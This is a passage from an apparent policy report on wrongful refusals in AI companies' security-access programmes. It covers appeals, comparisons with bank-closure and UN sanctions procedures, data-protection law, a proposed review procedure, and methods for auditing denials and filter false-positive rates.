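Here V₀ is the value of finishing the task on time with the blocked model, and V_d is the value of finishing it d days late. The substitute achieves a share q of the original quality and costs an extra k. Using it adds a probability r of a data leak that would do damage S. The "max" means the defender chooses the best available substitute, or abandons the task if every substitute would do more harm than good. V₀ should include benefits to other people, such as hospitals that use software a researcher helped fix.

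Suppose, using invented figures, that analysing an attack log is worth $100,000 on the first day and $10,000 less for each day of delay. A large firm can run an open model on its own servers. A hospital can pay an outside host to run the same model or have its staff read the log. Each substitute is 90% as good as the blocked model. Using the outside host adds a 2% risk of a leak that would cost $1 million.

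| | Large firm, own servers | Hospital, outside host | Hospital, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Value after the delay | $90,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| Value after lower quality | $81,000 | $81,000 | $45,000 |
| Extra cost | $2,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Expected cost of a leak | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Value left | $79,000 | $60,500 | $40,000 |
| Loss from the block | $21,000 | $39,500 | $60,000 |

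The hospital's best option is to use the outside host, but it still loses nearly twice as much from the block as the large firm does. About half of that loss comes from the risk of a leak. If that risk were above about 4%, the hospital would do better to read the log by hand.

The hospital can also use the estimate to decide whether to apply for access before an attack. If it expects one such attack every 20 years, and approval would prevent the block, approval is worth about $2,000 a year. That would justify spending a few days on the application, even if the hospital has no immediate use for the model.

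The defender's own records should show the delay and the extra cost. A defender who later gets access can run the same task on both models to compare their quality. Hugging Face could do this with its 17,000 log entries and the OpenAI models it can now use. The risk of a leak is much harder to estimate. Patients or clients may bear most of the damage, so a defender who counts only its own losses will underestimate the risk.

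A company can use the same estimates to set its filter. In the earlier example, a looser filter for approved users prevented about 540 false blocks for every extra malicious request it missed. If each false block cost $10 of someone's time, the 540 blocks would cost $5,400, so loosening the filter would be worthwhile only if the average missed request did less than $5,400 of harm. If one block in a hundred cost $20,000 and the rest still cost $10, that limit would rise to about $113,000. A company that treats every false block as a minor delay may therefore set its filter too strictly.

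## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and restoring access

A wrongful block harms a defender more the longer it lasts, so the harm depends largely on how quickly the company notices and reverses the mistake. In August 2026 OpenAI wrongly blocked a group of members it had already approved. Some reported that the attempted fix left them formally ineligible.

### How approved members lost access in August 2026

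OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue on 10 August. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users reported losing access on 19 August. The programme's page showed them the option to start verification, as if they had never applied. One had used Blue for a single day, and another had been in the programme for more than a month. Several wrote that they had received no warning.

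Someone replying for OpenAI then confirmed that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users" and told those users to look for an email and verify their identity again. On its help page, OpenAI apologised for what it called its own error. It warned that it would judge the new applications under its current requirements and that reapplying did not guarantee approval.

The second check went worse than the first for some users. Several could not open the verification form. One wrote that Persona, OpenAI's identity-checking firm, had accepted their ID but that OpenAI's system marked the attempt as failed. Another failed three times and then could not start again from the page. Another exchanged more than 20 messages with OpenAI's automated support and turned on extra security at its suggestion, then learned that support could not change or explain their status.

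The clearest account is *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). Its author had kept the same account and subscription throughout. Support confirmed that a technical fault had ended their access and told them to reapply, but they failed the new eligibility check. Support then said it could not restore the earlier approval and called the refusal a "definitive eligibility result".

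OpenAI's two explanations don't make clear what went wrong. The forum reply suggests that the fault switched off people's access, but the help page says OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. This could mean the fault had let people in without a proper check. If so, OpenAI had a good reason to check them again, and some who failed may never have qualified, but honest members still needed a warning and a reason.

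The August fault does not account for every complaint. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another forum thread, a user describes losing access on 7 July because their paid plan had lapsed. OpenAI told them by email to restore the plan and apply again. They bought the Pro plan and submitted the documents OpenAI had accepted before, but only got a prompt to retry. Other users on the thread failed on their first application. One, who was paying £90 a month and wanted to audit their own code, wrote that they now worried any security question might get their account banned.

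It is unclear how the August episode ended. The users in these threads did not report regaining access, and OpenAI's help page has no figures for how many members lost or regained it. In November the page still carried the apology and the instructions to reapply. The posts are users' own accounts, so they show that the recovery route failed for some members, but they can't be used to estimate what share.

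### What a refused user can do now

Reapplying, reporting an error and appealing are easy to confuse. Someone who reapplies asks for a new decision and leaves the old one in place. Someone who reports an error tells the company that its system may have made a mistake, which may help future users more than the person reporting it. An appeal sends the original decision to someone who can see the reasons for it and reverse it. The members who failed in August needed an appeal because OpenAI had approved them once and now had two contradictory results, but it offered them only a new application.

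At the time, OpenAI said that verification "does not support retries or appeals". OpenAI now allows some retries, but support staff still cannot override a refusal or describe the checks behind it.

OpenAI gives more help to members who lose access over a lapsed plan or a missing security key. It notifies them of the requirement that changed, and they can fix it. If the problem was account security, they must also verify their identity again, and OpenAI may still turn them down. OpenAI therefore explains only the refusals that members could mostly work out for themselves.

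Support staff who cannot see the reason for a refusal may also give bad advice. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user who had been in the programme since April could not turn on the required security settings for a work account. Support suggested using a personal email address, so the user opened a new account, passed the identity check and was still ineligible. Someone in the July thread believed that OpenAI automatically refuses new accounts. If that is right, support's advice led to the refusal.

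When a request is blocked, OpenAI asks approved users to send support the request's identifier, the time and the exact error. One approved user was repeatedly blocked after Codex condensed a long conversation to save space. In *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, a reply recommends the tool's feedback command and offers to forward the report to the team. The report may lead to a fix, but the user's task stays blocked in the meantime. When OpenAI temporarily limits API access over suspicious activity, it may restore access after a review, which the company rather than the user starts.

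Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days and recommends this when something has changed or they have stronger evidence. Applicants can't edit or cancel a submitted application. Someone who uploads the wrong certificate for Red Team Access may therefore wait two weeks for a refusal and another week before trying again, even if Anthropic meets its target.

Anthropic has also had a form for reporting false positives. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that one applicant posted online, told approved users to check that they were signed in to the right organisation and that the work fell within their approval. If both were true, they could send in the details, and a team would review the specific block. The email is dated 2 September, before Anthropic introduced its three tiers. This process is closer to an appeal than OpenAI's route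 because a person looks at a particular decision, but Anthropic did not promise to reverse a mistaken block or to reply by any date.

Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The programme's rules do not describe a hearing for members who deny the violation. Other losses of access are easier to undo. If an organisation with Red Team Access exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. This is harsh on the other users, but an administrator can see the cause and fix it without asking anyone.

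Several people in the July thread gave up on OpenAI and moved to Claude, which Anthropic had approved them to use. So a researcher whom one company wrongly refuses may still get access from another. This works only while the companies decide separately, and it doesn't help someone whose ID neither company's software can read.

### What the law gives bank customers and people on sanctions lists

British bank customers have recently gained some of the protection that Daybreak's members lacked. Under the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025, a bank that closes an account must usually give 90 days' notice, up from two months. It must also give specific reasons and tell the customer how to complain. The regulations apply to contracts made from 28 April 2026, with exceptions, including for serious crime. They don't cover refusals to open an account,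 and it is too early to know whether they prevent wrongful closures.

A customer who is unhappy with the bank's answer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms and is free for the customer. Small businesses and small charities can use it too. If the customer accepts the ombudsman's decision, the bank must comply. The ombudsman can consider evidence that the bank does not want the customer to see, so it can check the bank's reasons even if the bank keeps them confidential.

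The ombudsman finds for the customer in roughly a third of cases across all financial products, though the rate for account closures may be different. When a complaint about a closure succeeds, the customer often receives compensation for poor notice or delay, but the account stays shut. This is only a partial remedy for a remittance firm or a researcher who needs the service itself.

European Union law goes further for individuals. The Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 gives anyone legally resident in the EU a right to a basic bank account. A bank must open the account or refuse within ten business days of receiving a complete application, and it may refuse only on limited grounds, such as a breach of anti-money-laundering rules. It must normally give the specific reason for a refusal in writing. Applicants do not have to persuade the bank that they would be valuable customers, whereas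 Daybreak applicants have to do something close to that. But the right belongs to consumers, so it did not help the remittance firms and charities that had lost accounts.

The United Nations had to solve a harder version of the problem because much of its evidence came from intelligence services. The Security Council keeps a list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State, and governments must freeze their assets. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the EU measure freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, partly because nobody had told him the evidence against him or let him answer it. In 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to hear requests for removal from the list.

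The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, some of it confidential, questions the person who made the request and then makes a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the Council's sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep the name or a member refers the case to the full Council. A government therefore cannot block a removal by doing nothing.

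By the early 2020s the office had received about a hundred requests, and well over half of those it completed had ended in removal, including Kadi's. People with good cases are more likely to apply, and some had cut their ties to the groups after the Council listed them, so the removal rate does not mean that most names on the list were mistakes. Still, the removals show that an outsider can examine secret evidence and change the result. The office depends heavily on one person. It was vacant for nearly a year from August 2017, and nobody could make a recommendation during that time.

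### What a company may have to keep secret

Some reasons are illegal to give. In Britain, bank staff commit the offence of tipping off if they tell a customer that the bank has reported a suspicion about them and this is likely to harm an investigation. American law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them. A bank that closes an account because of such a report may be unable to explain the closure honestly without breaking the law.

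These bans apply to reports under financial-crime laws. An AI company that turns down an applicant usually has no similar duty, although a court order can forbid it to reveal a police request. When OpenAI declines to explain a refusal, it is probably doing so by choice, not to obey a rule against tipping off.

Withholding a detailed explanation can still be reasonable. The explanation might expose another customer's data or reveal which signals the company uses to catch banned users. It might also describe Persona's methods, which Persona may have a right to protect. These are reasons to keep the information from the applicant, but they don't prevent the company from showing it to a reviewer who has promised confidentiality.

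### Which laws could reach an AI company's refusal

Most of these remedies apply only to finance. Britain's closure rules and the EU's basic account rules apply to payment accounts, the Financial Ombudsman Service has no power over a company that sells access to a model, and the UN Ombudsperson deals only with that one sanctions list. A researcher could try competition law, as Dahabshiil did against Barclays, but would have to show that the AI company dominated its market, which is hard to argue while people are switching between companies.

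Data-protection law comes closest to giving people a right of appeal. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law allows it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

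One user in the July thread has lived in Estonia since birth but holds Russian citizenship, and uses an Estonian residence permit card as identification. They bought a security key for €94 to meet OpenAI's requirements, but Persona then could not verify their photographs of the card, even with different lighting, backgrounds and angles. If software alone refused such a person, a claim under Article 22 would probably depend on two questions.

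One question is whether a human took a real part in the decision. OpenAI says that it reviews applications, but it has not explained publicly how much of that work people do. An employee who only passes on the software's answer would probably not be enough. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over drivers whose accounts it had deactivated for suspected fraud, finding that the human role in those decisions was little more than symbolic. Having an outside firm do the checks may not help either. The same year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. A court might treat a failed result from Persona the same way.

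The other question is how much the refusal matters. The Uber drivers had lost their work. A bug hunter who earns most of her income using the model has a fairly good argument that losing it is comparable, but a student who can still use the ordinary model has a weak one. No court seems to have decided whether refusing someone a security tier of an AI model matters enough to count.

A claimant who won would get a review by a person and an explanation, but no right to approval. In 2025, the EU's highest court ruled in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people may ask for an intelligible account of how an automated system used their data. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Even if Article 22 does not apply, people can ask a company for the personal data it holds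 about them, and the company must normally answer within a month. The reply might reveal a misread date of birth or a mistaken link to someone else's account.

Companies do not have these rights, so the two-person testing firm could not use the GDPR to contest a refusal of access, though either tester could contest a failed check on their own identity. Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in 2025 but kept the right to human review of significant automated decisions.

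### A procedure that a company could adopt

An AI company can offer more than the law requires. The procedure below is based partly on the banking and sanctions rules and partly on what OpenAI and Anthropic already do. The time limits are suggestions.

1. Notice. The company emails the member before it removes access, or on the same day if the danger is immediate. The email states what the member is losing, from when, and how to appeal. An applicant gets the same information with a refusal.
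2. Reason category. The company chooses from a short published list, such as unconfirmed identity, account security, missing evidence of work, age or region, a link to another account, suspected misuse and the company's own error. American credit rules already provide lenders with a sample form of this kind, with reasons such as "unable to verify employment".
3. Provisional access. An organisation that loses Daybreak Red keeps Blue during the appeal, much as Anthropic already grants a lower tier while it considers an application for a higher one. Someone refused the lowest tier can still use a looser filter for a few low-risk tasks, such as reading logs and malware. The company can withhold even this if it suspects a stolen account or deliberate misuse.
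4. Human review. A person who did not make the first decision reads the file and any new evidence, and has the authority to reverse the result. Support staff can send cases to this person.
5. Deadline. The reviewer has two days if the member is responding to an attack, and otherwise ten. If the reviewer misses the deadline, provisional access continues and the case moves to the second stage automatically.
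6. Independent second stage. A reviewer outside the company, bound to confidentiality, sees the whole file, including the secret parts. A recommendation to restore access takes effect after three days unless a named executive rejects it in writing.
7. Restoration. The company returns the member's tier and settings and clears the record of failed attempts. It does the same for everyone else who lost access because of the same mistake.
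8. Correction. Engineers repair the rule or filter that caused the mistake and add the case to the tests they run before each update.

The second stage copies the UN's rule that a recommendation stands unless someone acts to stop it, but lets the company make the final decision. An AI company will probably insist on having that power, since it may be held responsible for what the member does next. The executive's written refusals would at least leave a record. Several companies could share one outside reviewer, which would cost less and make the reviewer less dependent on any one company.

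Restoration has to include people who have already appealed and lost. *Banned for no reason, terrible support* describes a wave of mistaken bans of OpenAI accounts some time before the August fault. The user who wrote it appealed at once and got an automatic reply upholding the ban. Later that day OpenAI told everyone to wait, then restored the users who had not appealed. Support told this user that it could not override a failed appeal. If this one person's report is accurate, they would have been better off not appealing.

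### The procedure applied to one case

Suppose OpenAI had used this procedure in August 2026. A hypothetical bug hunter has had access since July, and the fault affects her account. She works on a shared computer at a community workshop, and OpenAI once banned someone else who used it.

| Date | What happens | What she can use |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | OpenAI emails her that its verification was faulty, gives "company error" as the reason and asks her to verify again | Log and malware analysis |
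| 20 August | Persona accepts her ID, but the software refuses her account and gives "link to another account" as the reason. She appeals and attaches her bounty profile | Log and malware analysis |
| 24 August | A reviewer confirms her identity but cannot rule out that she controls the banned account, and upholds the refusal | Log and malware analysis |
| 25 August | She asks for the second stage and explains that she shares a computer | Log and malware analysis |
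| 1 September | The outside reviewer finds that the banned user had a different security key and often signed in while she was signed in elsewhere, and recommends restoring her access | Log and malware analysis |
| 3 September | OpenAI accepts the recommendation and clears her failed attempt | All of Daybreak Blue |
| 10 September | Engineers change the rule so that a shared computer alone cannot cause a refusal. They check earlier refusals and restore 14 other people | All of Daybreak Blue |

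She loses part of her access for 15 days. The reason category matters most on 25 August, when it lets her supply the one fact the reviewer lacks. Without it, she would probably assume the problem was her ID and send another photograph of her passport, which OpenAI has already accepted.

If the banned account had been hers, she could have told the same story about a shared computer. The outside reviewer would have checked her story against the sign-in records, which she could neither see nor change, and upheld the refusal. OpenAI could have withdrawn the provisional access as soon as it had evidence that she was lying.

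### Attackers, costs and people who never appeal

A guilty user in that position would still have learned that OpenAI had linked the two accounts, and might buy a new laptop before trying again. This is a real drawback of giving reasons, but a category reveals much less than the signal behind it, because the user would not know whether the link came from the computer, a payment card or a phone number. The companies already accept that some reasons are safe to give. OpenAI tells members when they have lost access because their plan lapsed, and Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from testing firms.

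Rejecting applicants without giving reasons also hurts honest people more than determined attackers. A criminal with ten stolen identities can change one detail at a time and see which application gets through, while an honest researcher has one identity and, if the users' reports are right, perhaps three attempts.

"Suspected misuse" is the hardest reason to disclose because disclosing it warns an attacker that the company is watching. The company could withhold that reason during an investigation, provided it immediately gave the outside reviewer the full explanation and the reviewer set a date to revisit the case.

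Appeals also cost money. Suppose a programme refuses 10,000 people a year and 1,000 of them appeal. Each first review costs $60 in staff time, and 200 cases go on to a second stage that costs $400 each. The total is $140,000. If 300 people get their access back, each restoration costs about $467, which is more than the $400 a year that the independent researcher in the earlier example brings in. Unless she stays for several years, the company loses money by hearing her appeal.

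The public may still gain, because her work also helps other people. On the earlier figures, if an incident would do $20 million of damage, admitting her leaves society $850 a year better off after the cost of checks, or $383 in the first year after the cost of the appeal. If an incident would do $50 million of damage, restoring her access is a mistake, even if the original refusal was unfair. Reviewers therefore have to judge the risk as well as whether the company followed its own rules.

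Companies may need some pressure to pay for appeals, because the public gets most of the benefit. The Financial Ombudsman Service charges a bank several hundred pounds for each case beyond a small free allowance, which gives the bank a reason to settle good complaints early. A similar fee for the outside reviewer would make an AI company pay for a wrongful refusal, although it might also tempt the company to settle with bad applicants.

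The appeals procedure may get little use. Researchers in the forum threads cancelled their subscriptions and went to a competitor, and someone who never receives a notice may not know there is anything to appeal. Those who do appeal will tend to have time, good English and experience of writing to companies. A small number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a programme makes few mistakes.

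An appeals procedure that few people use can still help many others if the company looks for more cases with the same cause. In the invented case, one appeal led to 15 restored accounts. But this search finds only the kinds of mistake that somebody has appealed against. If the software misreads one country's residence card and everyone who holds that card gives up, reviewers won't learn of the problem through appeals.

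## Auditing a programme for wrongful exclusion

Appeals alert a company only to mistakes that someone contests. Suppose 1,000 independent researchers qualify for a programme under its stated purpose. Of these, 400 never apply, 100 give up during the identity check and the company refuses 50. Ten of the 50 appeal and six win. The company can truthfully report that it corrected six mistakes, but all 50 refusals were wrong and another 100 people left without a decision. The company also can't tell from its records which of the 400 had no use for the programme and which expected a refusal or did not want to hand over their ID.

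The company approves the other 450, but those who don't notice when a filter sends their work to a weaker model won't appeal either.

### What an auditor should count

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, denial and withdrawal rates | Share of started applications that end each way, by applicant type, size and country | Leaves out people who never start |
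| Decision time | Median and slowest 5%, including applications still waiting | A quick wrong refusal improves it |
| False-positive rate by task | Share of harmless requests of each kind that the system blocks, refuses or diverts | One filter update can change it |
| Successful appeals | Share of appeals that reverse the decision, and share of denials that anyone appeals | A high rate may mean many mistakes or generous reviewers |
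| Misuse among approved users | Share of approved accounts with confirmed misuse, with stolen accounts counted separately | A low rate may mean weak monitoring |

An auditor needs to know the misuse rate as well, because a company could avoid every wrongful denial by approving everyone. But misuse is so rare that finding none is weak evidence of low risk. If an auditor finds no misuse among 1,000 approved researchers in a year, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 330, at 95% confidence. In the earlier example, the company could justify serving the independent researcher only if her annual risk of misuse was below 1 in 20,000. To support that figure, an auditor would need about 60,000 researchers with no incident for a year, and OpenAI counts Daybreak's users in the thousands.

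### What British banks' records lacked

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks treat customers, attempted a similar count in 2023. Some people feared that banks were closing accounts because of customers' political views. The FCA asked 34 banks and payment firms how many accounts they had refused, suspended or closed in a year, and why.

All 34 firms answered the FCA's questions for *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), but some counted customers and others counted accounts, so the report gave ranges instead of averages. The widest range was for basic bank accounts, which the nine largest providers must offer to eligible people who can't get another account. Refusal rates for these accounts ran from 1% to 35.7% even among the middle half of firms.

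A year later, the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) traced much of that difference to how firms recorded applications. Some firms checked for financial crime before customers reached the basic-account form, so they reported few refusals. An AI company could also report few refusals by counting only applicants who pass the identity check. An auditor comparing two programmes has to count applicants from the moment they open the form.

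Many firms could not tell the FCA how many customers from a given type of business they had turned away. Several changed their stated reasons after staff reread the files, and many had listed large numbers of cases under "other". The FCA then ran a pilot in which it read files itself, but it found few relevant cases because firms could not easily identify politically active customers. Instead of extending the pilot, it asked senior managers to sign statements that they had not closed accounts over lawful political views. Signing gives a named person a reason to check, but it does not provide an independent finding.

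The FCA found no evidence that firms had closed accounts for political reasons, though it warned that poor records limited this conclusion. It told firms to record the reason for each refusal and to monitor whether automated screening produced worse results for particular groups. An AI company that wants a useful audit next year needs to start keeping such records now, including the stage at which each applicant stopped.

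### Reviewing a sample of past decisions

If the records are good enough, outside experts can judge a random sample of decisions again.

1. The auditor lists every denial in a period and sorts the list into groups, such as individuals and large firms.
2. The auditor draws a random sample from each group, adds some approvals and hides the outcomes.
3. Two security experts separately judge each file against the programme's stated purpose. They may answer "can't tell".
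4. A third expert settles disagreements. The auditor reports the share of denials that were wrong and the share that nobody could judge.

The same method works for automated blocks, but the auditor should first sample users and then take a few blocks from each. Otherwise a handful of heavy users could fill the sample.

The number of files depends on how precise the answer must be:

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

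Here p is the expected rate, e is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Estimating a wrongful-denial rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or 385 files after rounding up. The auditor needs that many from each group, so four groups require 1,540 files. If each review costs $60, as in the earlier appeals example, two reviews per file would cost about $185,000. Groups with few denials need smaller samples. For a group with 500 denials, 218 files are enough, and for one with 40, the auditor should read them all.

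Differences between groups are harder to measure. With 385 files from each group, the audit could distinguish a wrongful-denial rate of 7% for large firms from one of 13% for individuals. It could not reliably distinguish 10% from 13%, because the margin of error on the difference is about 4.5 percentage points.

### Why nobody knows the right answer

A larger sample doesn't correct the reviewers' own mistakes. Suppose they recognise 80% of wrongful denials but also judge 5% of correct denials to be wrongful. If 10% of denials were wrongful, they would report a rate of 12.5%. If 2% were wrongful, they would report 6.5%, more than three times the true rate.

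An auditor can estimate these error rates by adding files for which the correct answer is already clear, and then adjust the result:

true rate = (reported rate − share wrongly cleared) / (share recognised − share wrongly cleared)

In the example, this gives (12.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 10%.

Auditors have difficulty finding enough cases in which the right decision is clear. They cannot know what a refused applicant would have done with access. The application file may mislead them, because a criminal's fake consultancy may have excellent paperwork and a legitimate self-taught bug hunter may have almost none. An approved user with a clean record may also have misused the model and hidden it.

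An audit should report exclusions caused by mistakes in applying the rules separately from those caused by the rules themselves, because better training for reviewers would fix only the mistakes. For example, refusing the eight-month-old testing firm described earlier would follow Anthropic's rules correctly but still shut out two legitimate testers.

To help find out whether it is refusing useful defenders, a company could admit a random tenth of its borderline applicants to the lowest tier, monitor them closely, and compare their work with that of ordinary members after six months. However, a patient attacker might behave well for that long, and the trial would be far too small to measure rare misuse.

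### Test applications and standard prompts

An auditor can recruit real researchers to apply with their own documents, because old files don't show what applying is like. The researchers would apply in pairs that differ in one important respect. For example, two bug hunters with similar records might apply in the same week, one with a passport and the other with a residence permit. Investigators have long used such pairs to detect discrimination in housing.

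The pairs never match perfectly, and recruiting hundreds would be expensive. Test applications are therefore better for finding broken steps than for estimating rates. A few test applications would probably have revealed that the verification form failed to open for some Daybreak members in August.

The auditor also needs the company's permission. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* limits access to approved internal users and work, so a member who lent an account to an auditor could lose access. A few executives can authorise the test without telling the staff who review applications.

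Testing the filters is cheaper. The auditor sends the same requests several times through accounts at every tier, including an unverified account, and records each refusal, block and diversion. Some requests should be ones the tier is meant to refuse, because otherwise a filter that allowed everything would get a perfect score. Estimating a false-positive rate near 2% to within 1 percentage point takes 753 harmless requests for each kind of task.

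In its August test, OpenAI already ran one set of advanced requests at different tiers. The student competition prompts that Campbell and colleagues studied could supply realistic defensive requests.

The choice of requests can change the result completely. Vals AI, a firm that tests models, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. In the small anonymous test described earlier, the same model's filters blocked none of 15 exam questions on computer security. Vals AI also published two sets of scores, one that accepted the older model's answers when requests were diverted to it and one that counted every refusal as a failure. An auditor should settle the requests and the counting rule before testing begins, and keep some requests secret so that the company can't tune its filters to them.

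### Asking people who never applied

An auditor needs a survey to find people who never applied, and has to get their names from somewhere other than the AI company. CVE credits, bug bounty platforms, open-source contributor records and lists of hospitals would supply some. The survey would ask whether people had heard of the programme, where in the process they stopped and what they used instead.

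A British survey estimated that 1.1 million adults had no payment account in May 2022, a figure that banks' records of refused applications could not have provided. Some of these adults didn't want an account, so the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) planned further work on who had tried and failed to get one. The FCA also published independent research on the experiences of some of the most financially excluded consumers.

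People with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey, and this may have happened in the World Bank's survey of remittance firms. The auditor can phone a random sample of those who did not reply to see whether their experiences differ. Respondents may also overrate their chances of approval, so an expert should check the evidence of some who believe they would have qualified. Even a careful survey will miss many beginners and people whose work is confidential, because they rarely appear on public lists.

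### What published appeal figures show

The largest set of appeal statistics comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which lets users challenge online platforms' decisions about their posts and accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms themselves, which reversed 30%. The law has therefore helped correct many decisions, but the reversal rate does not measure how often platforms were wrong when nobody appealed.

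Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles complaints about Facebook, TikTok and other platforms. According to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could see the disputed content. In 72% of its decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Including those defaults would raise the users' success rate to 88%, but they don't show whether the platforms' original decisions were correct.

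Account suspension is the closest match to losing an access tier, and the centre could do least about it. Users sent it more than 14,000 requests, of which more than 5,000 fell within its remit. It received enough material to judge fewer than 150, and overturned about a third of those. Its decisions do not bind the platforms, and it often doesn't learn whether they complied. Eder, Russo and colleagues also found, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, that poor cooperation and information-sharing by platforms limited several of these bodies. An auditor of an access programme would need a guaranteed right to the files before starting work.

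Anthropic (2026) similarly reported 1.45 million account bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals in the second half of 2025. About 3% of appeals succeeded, roughly the same share as in the two previous half-years and about a tenth of the rate on EU platforms. Anthropic's bans may be more accurate, its reviewers may be stricter, or more of the people who appeal may be spammers. The totals do not show which of these explains the difference, and they do not list members of the Cyber Verification Program separately.

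### What the companies publish about their programmes

OpenAI reported in September that Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, but it gave no number for refusals or withdrawals. Anthropic publishes its target decision times but not the actual ones. In an earlier version of its rules, *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, Anthropic acknowledged that it would "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", but it did not estimate how often.

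The published figures on filters are mostly relative. Anthropic stated that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology diversions by about 85%. The rate could have fallen from 10% of biology questions to 1.5%, or from 1% to 0.15%. A security researcher deciding whether to rely on a model needs the absolute rate for her kind of work.

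No 2026 bill, technical standard or company commitment appears to require such figures for access programmes. The state laws on frontier AI described earlier address the harm a model may do and don't cover how companies treat the people they refuse access.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest, because it requires online platforms to report how many complaints they receive, the median time to decide them and how many decisions they reverse. Platforms must also give indicators of their automated moderation's error rate. These rules cover content moderation, so they probably don't apply to a decision to refuse someone an access tier. But Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) shows that the company already completes the EU's standard templates for some of its features. It could use a similar form for its access programme.

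### Who should do the audit

Researchers worried about companies' control over access even before the current programmes existed. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It found that developers could favour research that suited their own priorities and could suspend people for testing a model's safety. Few developers had an adequate appeals process. It recommended faster appeals for researchers and an independent body to manage their access.

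Since then, Anthropic has published its appeal totals, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have opened tiers to individual researchers. But the companies still choose most of the members.

| Auditor | Independence | Access to data | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Low, since it works for the company that set the rules | Full | Strong |
| Contracted firm | Moderate, since the company usually chooses and pays it | Whatever the contract allows | Strong if the contract is |
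| Regulator | High, unless the government also helps choose members | Can demand records if the law allows | Usually strong |
| Security community panel | High, though members may know or compete with applicants | Depends on the company's consent | Harder to protect as the panel grows |

A regulator looks like the best auditor, but even an established one can't get records that firms never kept, as the FCA found. No regulator has a clear power to demand refusal figures from an AI company. In the United States, the government would also be auditing some decisions it had helped make, such as those on Anthropic's Specialized Access.

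For now, the best arrangement is probably for the company's own team to produce the counts every month and an outside firm to review a sample once a year. A panel of independent researchers and small defenders would choose the firm and write the test requests, without seeing anyone's application. The contract should let the firm pick its own files and publish its findings without the company's approval.

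### Protecting users' research and the filters

Companies have good reason to worry about showing these files to an outsider. A blocked request may describe an unpatched flaw, and an auditor's laptop would be an attractive target for attackers.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes the risks of letting outsiders test a model, such as stolen credentials, accidental leaks and access that outlasts the job. The proposed controls include giving each person only the access they need and setting an end date. The work, which Google supported, concerns safety testers, but the same controls would suit an audit of refusals. An auditor of refusals needs decision files and the ability to send requests, but does not need to see the model's internal workings.

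The auditor could read the files on the company's own computers, with clients' names removed, and take away only the totals. The published report could leave out any group with fewer than ten applicants, so that nobody could identify, for example, the only applicant from a small country. The sample of blocked requests would not include customers whose data the company doesn't keep, such as testers with strict confidentiality agreements. The auditor could partly make up for this by sending requests through test accounts with the same settings as those customers' accounts.

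Figures on the filters need more care. A table of how many attacks get through for each kind of task would show criminals where to try, so only the company and the auditor should see it. False-positive rates for broad tasks, such as malware analysis, reveal much less, and anyone with an ordinary account can already find out by trial and error what gets blocked. The company could also delay publication until after the next filter update, though defenders would then be choosing a model from old figures.
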